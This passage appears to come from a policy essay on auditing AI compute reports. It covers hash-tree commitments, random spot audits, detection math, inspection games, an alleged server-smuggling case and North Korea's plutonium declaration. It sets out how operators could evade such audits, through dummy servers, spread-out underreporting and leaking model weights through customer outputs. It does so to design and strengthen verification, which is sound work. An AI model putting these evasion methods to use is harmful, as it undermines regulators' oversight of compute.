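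The tax data are also weakest on companies. The IRS says its projections don't fully represent corporate tax noncompliance because it lacks data. GAO reports that even the best examiners may not consistently find sophisticated evasion through partnerships and similar businesses.

Other differences favour compute reporting. Some of the 55% comes from confusion and poor record-keeping, and GAO notes that the IRS can't reliably separate this from deliberate evasion. An operator's computers log chip use automatically, so honest error should cause much less misreporting. A large operator would also need many employees to maintain false records, and any of them could disclose the fraud.

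IRS officials told GAO that third-party reports deter misreporting partly because taxpayers know the IRS receives them. A hidden comparison could also deter misreporting, without anyone reading C's bill, if C expected a failed check to lead to an inspection of its records.

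## Spot audits of committed records

In a spot audit, an inspector picks a few of C's records at random and compares them with the chips they describe. C doesn't know which records the inspector will pick, so any false record could expose it. No regulator appears to have audited AI compute this way.

### Committing before the draw

At the end of the month, C writes a record of each chip's hours, commits to all 100,000 records and enters its figure in the private sum. C and the regulator draw the sample only after this, because if C knew the sample before it committed, it could write true records for the sampled chips and false ones for the rest. C then opens the sampled records, and the inspector checks them against C's logs and the chips.

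Neither side should control which chips are drawn for audit, because C would choose chips with true records and the regulator could choose the chips that run C's most secret project. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses a coin-flip protocol for a similar problem. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. But whoever reveals last learns the result first and could refuse to continue, so the rules should treat a refusal by C as a failed audit.

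In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) says an inspector would confirm a sampled chip's serial number, which also shows that the operator hasn't secretly sold the chip, then read its logs and look for signs of tampering. Shavit expects that an operator with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's signatures, but that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. An inspection can therefore expose altered hardware that a proof over signed readings would not detect.

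### Opening one record from a hash tree

C could commit to its whole file with a single hash, but it would then have to reveal the whole file to open one record. A hash tree avoids this. With four records, C attaches a random number to each and hashes it to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

h12 = hash(h1, h2)

h34 = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(h12, h34)

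C publishes only the root. To open record 3, C reveals the record, its random number, h4 and h12. The inspector computes h3 from the record and its random number, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. If the result matches the published root, record 3 was in the tree when C published the root. The random numbers keep h4 and h12 from revealing anything about the other records.

A tree for 100,000 records has 17 levels, so C reveals 17 hashes (544 bytes) with each record. The hashes also show the record's position in the tree. If the tree follows the order of the chip registry, C can't answer a request for one chip with another chip's record.

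### Tying the records to the entered figure

If C committed to 100,000 true records and still entered 20 million, every opened record would match its chip and the audit would find nothing wrong. C therefore also has to prove that the counts in the tree add up to the figure in its shares.

The servers can check this by adding up Pedersen commitments to the counts, as in the design where chips sign commitments. Each record in the tree must then include the commitment to its count, and the inspector checks that the commitment in each opened record matches the one on the servers' list.

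Each count also needs a range proof, which shows that it lies between 0 and 720 hours. Without one, C could write 99,999 true records and enter minus 39,999,400 hours in the last, which would bring the sum down to 20 million. A sample of 300 would miss that record 99.7% of the time. With range proofs, C can hide at most the 600 hours that each chip ran, so to hide 40 million chip-hours it must enter zero for 66,667 chips, two-thirds of the total.

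### The chance of catching a false report

Let q be the share of records that are false, d the chance that an inspection recognises a false record, and n the size of the sample. Each draw exposes C with probability d × q, so C escapes all n draws with probability (1 − d × q)^n:

chance of catching C = 1 − (1 − d × q)^n

(This treats the draws as independent. Drawing without repeats improves the regulator's chances very slightly.) The table assumes that inspections recognise every false record.

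| Chip-hours C hides | Share of chips entered as zero | Chance that 10 records expose C | Chance that 300 records expose C | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 67% | 99.998% | Almost 100% | 3 |
| 12 million | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 0.6 million | 1% | 10% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.06 million | 0.1% | 1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

A sample of 10 records has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of missing the lie of 40 million chip-hours, and an 89% chance of exposing the 12 million chip-hours that C could hide within the margin of the electricity check. The required sample size depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the number of chips, so 300 records would work as well for an operator with ten million chips.

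Imperfect inspections reduce these chances. If each inspection of a false record has an independent 50% chance of recognising it, a sample of 300 exposes the 1% lie 78% of the time instead of 95%. If C instead uses one forgery method that is equally likely to fool every inspection or none, the chance is about 48%, and a larger sample can raise it only to 50%.

C could also underreport every chip's hours by a small amount. Suppose the inspector can measure a chip's hours only to within 5%. C could take 30 hours off every chip's count and hide 3 million chip-hours in total, and each record would still pass inspection on its own. The regulator could look for this by checking whether most records in a sample show fewer hours than the inspector measured.

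### Shavit's chip samples

Shavit uses the same mathematics to look for forbidden training runs. In his proposal, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory, at random times. An inspector who finds one fingerprint from a forbidden run has caught the operator. If a run lasts one inspection period of t days, uses a share q of the operator's chips, and each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, the sample needed to catch it with probability p is

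n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × t)))

The term 1 − e^(−f × t) is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint, and it plays the same role as d. With one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period, this chance is 95%. To catch a run on 1% of the chips with 90% probability, the inspector needs 242 chips, compared with 230 if every chip were certain to hold evidence.

For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would have a 90% probability of catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's notification threshold. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would take 24,300 inspections, while catching one of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take only 60. The 90% probability applies to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because fingerprints taken before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation.

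Operators could collude by each contributing a few chips to a shared run. To catch this, Shavit proposes sampling the world's chips as if one operator owned them all. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the number of chips, so a world with 30 million chips would need about 700.

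### When lying stops paying

An audit can deter C without being certain to catch it. Let G be C's gain from an undetected lie, F the penalty and p the chance that the regulator catches C. Suppose C also loses its gain when that happens. Lying pays on average only if (1 − p) × G is larger than p × F, so it stops paying when

p > G / (G + F)

| Penalty compared with the gain | Chance of detection must exceed | Sample needed if C falsifies 1% of its records |
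|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 91% | 239 |
| Equal | 50% | 69 |
| Four times | 20% | 23 |
| Nine times | 10% | 11 |

If C keeps its gain even after the regulator catches C, for example because it has already trained and copied a model, the condition becomes p > G/F. Audits can then deter C only if the penalty exceeds the gain.

C can also choose how much to hide. Suppose its gain is proportional to the hidden chip-hours, and hiding all 60 million would be worth V. Falsifying a small share q of the records gains C q × V, and the audit catches it with a probability of about n × d × q. The expected penalty is therefore at least as large as the gain if F is at least V / (n × d). The same penalty deters larger lies, because C also risks losing a larger gain. At the invented price of $2 per chip-hour, V is $120 million. With perfect inspections, the penalty must be at least $400,000 for a sample of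 300, or $12 million for a sample of 10.

A hidden training run doesn't fit that assumption, because half a run may be worth nothing even if the whole run is worth a great deal. But a large run is easy to catch. If C hid 40 million chip-hours to gain $1 billion, a sample of 10 with perfect inspections would make the lie unprofitable at any penalty above about $17,000. Sampling is therefore unlikely to be the weak point in an audit for large lies. It is much more doubtful that inspectors would recognise false records and that someone would enforce the penalty.

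### Covert adversaries and inspection games

Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for an opponent who cheats only when it can expect to get away with it. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell define a standard of security between protocols that assume everyone follows the rules and protocols that stop every departure. A protocol meets their standard if the honest parties catch a cheat with at least some fixed probability, such as 90%. For example, one party might prepare ten scrambled copies of a computation and let the other open nine at random before using the tenth. If one copy is faulty, this check has a 90% chance of finding it.

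Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies this idea to treaties between rival states. Unlike an open attacker, which can keep trying, a covert one fails the first time someone notices it. If C lied every month and each month's audit had a 20% chance of catching it, C would have only a 7% chance of going a year undetected.

Aumann and Lindell's standard covers only departures from a protocol, so a covertly secure private sum would still accept C's 20 million. The spot audit applies the same reasoning to the input, so it needs evidence from outside the protocol.

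The calculation so far also takes the audits as given, but audits cost money, and a regulator may skip them if it expects honesty. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, analysed one for arms control in 1962. Suppose an audit costs the regulator $1 million, an undetected lie does $50 million of harm, an audit catches a lie 95% of the time, and the penalty is four times C's gain. If C never lied, the regulator would save money by not auditing, and C would then start to lie. In the stable outcome, both act at random. The regulator audits in about 21% of months, so on average C neither gains nor loses by lying. C lies in about 2% of months, just often enough to make an audit worth its cost.

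In this simple game, a larger fine lets the regulator audit less often but doesn't make C lie less often. The regulator does better if it can bind itself, for example through a law that requires audits in a quarter of all months, chosen at random. C then does best by never lying, and the regulator can't save money by skipping an audit.

Limiting the number of inspections creates another weakness. If C knew the regulator had used its last inspection of the year in October, C could lie freely in November and December. Committed records reduce this problem because the regulator can audit November's records the following spring, provided C still has to keep the evidence.

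### Honest mistakes in the sample

A mismatch doesn't show whether C lied. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if operators can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation.

If ordinary faults make one in a thousand of C's records wrong, a monthly sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong record. A regulator that accused C after any mismatch would therefore wrongly accuse an honest C about three times a year. Requiring at least three mismatches in the same sample would reduce this to about once in 23 years, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a C that had falsified 1% of its records from 95% to 58%.

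After any mismatch, the regulator could better distinguish the two cases by drawing 3,000 more records. It would expect about 3 wrong ones if C was honest and about 30 if C had falsified 1%. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure of escalating disclosure and investigation, which must end by attributing the mismatch to either error or malice. If C can't produce a record that matches its commitment, Cankaya counts that as a failed challenge without going through this procedure. Otherwise C could evade any request by claiming to have lost the record.

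### The privacy cost

The regulator could instead ask C to open its entry in the private sum. The published total is 185 million, so opening C's entry of 20 million would reveal that A, B and D entered 165 million between them. If B also opened its entry, the regulator would know that A and D entered 120 million between them, and opening a third entry would reveal the fourth.

Opening a random sample of records is less private than it sounds, because the regulator can use it to estimate C's total. In the example every chip ran for 600 hours, so one true record and the number of chips are enough to work out C's 60 million. Real chips would vary. If their hours typically differed from the average by 100, a sample of 300 would give C's total to within about 1.1 million chip-hours in 95% of cases, and a sample of 10 to within about 6 million. With a sample large enough to catch a 1% lie, the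 regulator can therefore estimate C's true use to within about 2% and, if C was honest, also estimate the combined use of the other three.

The operators can avoid this if an independent inspector checks the opened records and tells the regulator only whether they matched. Cankaya proposes using isolated computers in the operator's own building, where each side's machine checks the sampled data and only a verdict they agree on is released. A rigged machine could still leak one bit through the verdict by causing a fault on purpose, so Cankaya suggests limiting the number of faults allowed before an investigation.

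Visits also reveal where chips are and how the operator arranges them. Shavit suggests instead moving sampled servers to a neutral site after the operator removes sensitive parts such as storage.

### Challenges to recorded network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues apply the same commit-then-challenge order to all data that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on the cables hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the work the operator declared. The operator receives a copy of every hash through a passive optical splitter, so it can confirm that the devices aren't leaking anything else.

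The design is intended for clusters of 100,000 or more chips, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges detect misreporting of 0.1% of the records with 96% probability, regardless of traffic volume.

A secret model could make up much less than 0.1% of the traffic. A single 100-gigabit link, which they call typical at the edge of a data center, can carry about 32,400 terabytes in a month. If C smuggled out a one-terabyte model over a fully used link, about 0.003% of that month's traffic would be false. The 3,200 challenges would have about a 9% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would take roughly 97,000 challenges.

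An operator might also hide data in the answers its AI models give to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, even when the verifier repeats the computations. At that rate, the operator could export a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer, and the researchers expect more predictable software to lower this rate.

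Traffic records can help check what kind of work C did. Cankaya would have the secure facility rerun sampled jobs and compare the results with the committed traffic. The verifier could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. But the records don't measure chip-hours, and on their own they can't stop a hidden run whose results stay inside the building. Cankaya also expects that totals such as a model's training operations, which are the kind of figure a private sum reports, will not be enough to prevent covert AI development.

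### Dummy servers

The $2.5 billion smuggling case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 also suggests how an operator might fool inspectors of AI hardware. According to the Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers from a US manufacturer, and the defendants had many of them sent on to China. Prosecutors allege that the group staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, in the warehouses where the real ones were supposed to be. The group allegedly used replicas to try to deceive the manufacturer's own auditors in August 2025, and reused some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection after moving labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer.

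The indictment also describes attempts to influence the auditors. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises allegations that one defendant managed access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports prosecutors' claim that an auditor who should have been on site for another inspection was "offsite, entertaining himself".

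One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. The details about the dummy servers come from the indictment and remain allegations.

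If they are true, a larger sample would not have helped, because all the replicas carried plausible stickers. In the formula for detection, d would have been close to zero for every server. A compute inspector should disconnect the server from any network, then switch the chip on and send it a fresh random challenge, which a non-working replica can't sign. If the server stayed connected, a replica containing a simple computer could pass the challenge to the real chip elsewhere and return its answer.

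The inspectors in the alleged scheme were looking at servers in storage, where no one expects a machine to be running. Chips in use in a data center would be much harder to fake. But the operator in the scheme also allegedly chose a friendly auditor, which would damage a compute audit just as much, so operators should have no say in who inspects them.

### North Korea's plutonium declaration

On 4 May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspections began that month. Whether the report was correct and whether it was complete were separate questions, as they are for C's records. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) reports that the country declared separating about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, too little for a crude bomb.

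*Presentations by David Albright* recounts that inspectors sampled both the plutonium North Korea had declared and the waste from the plant that produced it. Plutonium and the waste from its separation carry matching traces of the fuel they came from. Americium also builds up in purified plutonium at a known rate, so inspectors can estimate when the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that the agency's results did not match the declared plutonium and waste, and suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

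Sampling exposed a false declaration within months, but the agency couldn't tell whether grams or kilograms were missing. The inspectors had sampled what North Korea presented, not a random selection from a complete list. With a random sample of C's registered chips, an auditor could estimate how much computation C had hidden on those chips, but not what it ran on unregistered ones.

To settle the question, the IAEA asked to visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the agency called for a special inspection, which North Korea also rejected. In May 1994, the country was unloading fuel rods from which inspectors could have reconstructed the reactor's history. Hans Blix, the agency's head, warned that the chance to select and secure rods for measurement would disappear within days (Los Angeles Times, 1994). C's committed records would not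 have this problem, but C could still scrap or replace chips before an inspector arrived.

The penalty was weak. In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and fuel oil deliveries for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. In 2002 the IAEA still could not verify the declaration North Korea had made ten years earlier. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. By September 2022 the agency had had no access to the country since April 2009, according to a report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace.

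If someone enforces the penalty only with probability e, the condition for deterrence becomes

p > G / (G + e × F)

If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating and is certain to be enforced, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter cheating. If the chance of enforcement is one in ten, the chance of detection must exceed 71%. If nobody will enforce the penalty, even certain detection won't deter cheating. A government can fine a company under domestic law or cut off the company's chip supply, but it may protect the company if a treaty cap binds them both.

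In a treaty between rivals, each side could instead punish cheating by no longer observing the cap itself. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The threat to abandon the cap doesn't need a court to enforce it, and North Korea faced no similar threat from the IAEA. But leaving the treaty also hurts the state that leaves, so the threat may not be credible as a response to a lie of 0.6 million chip-hours.
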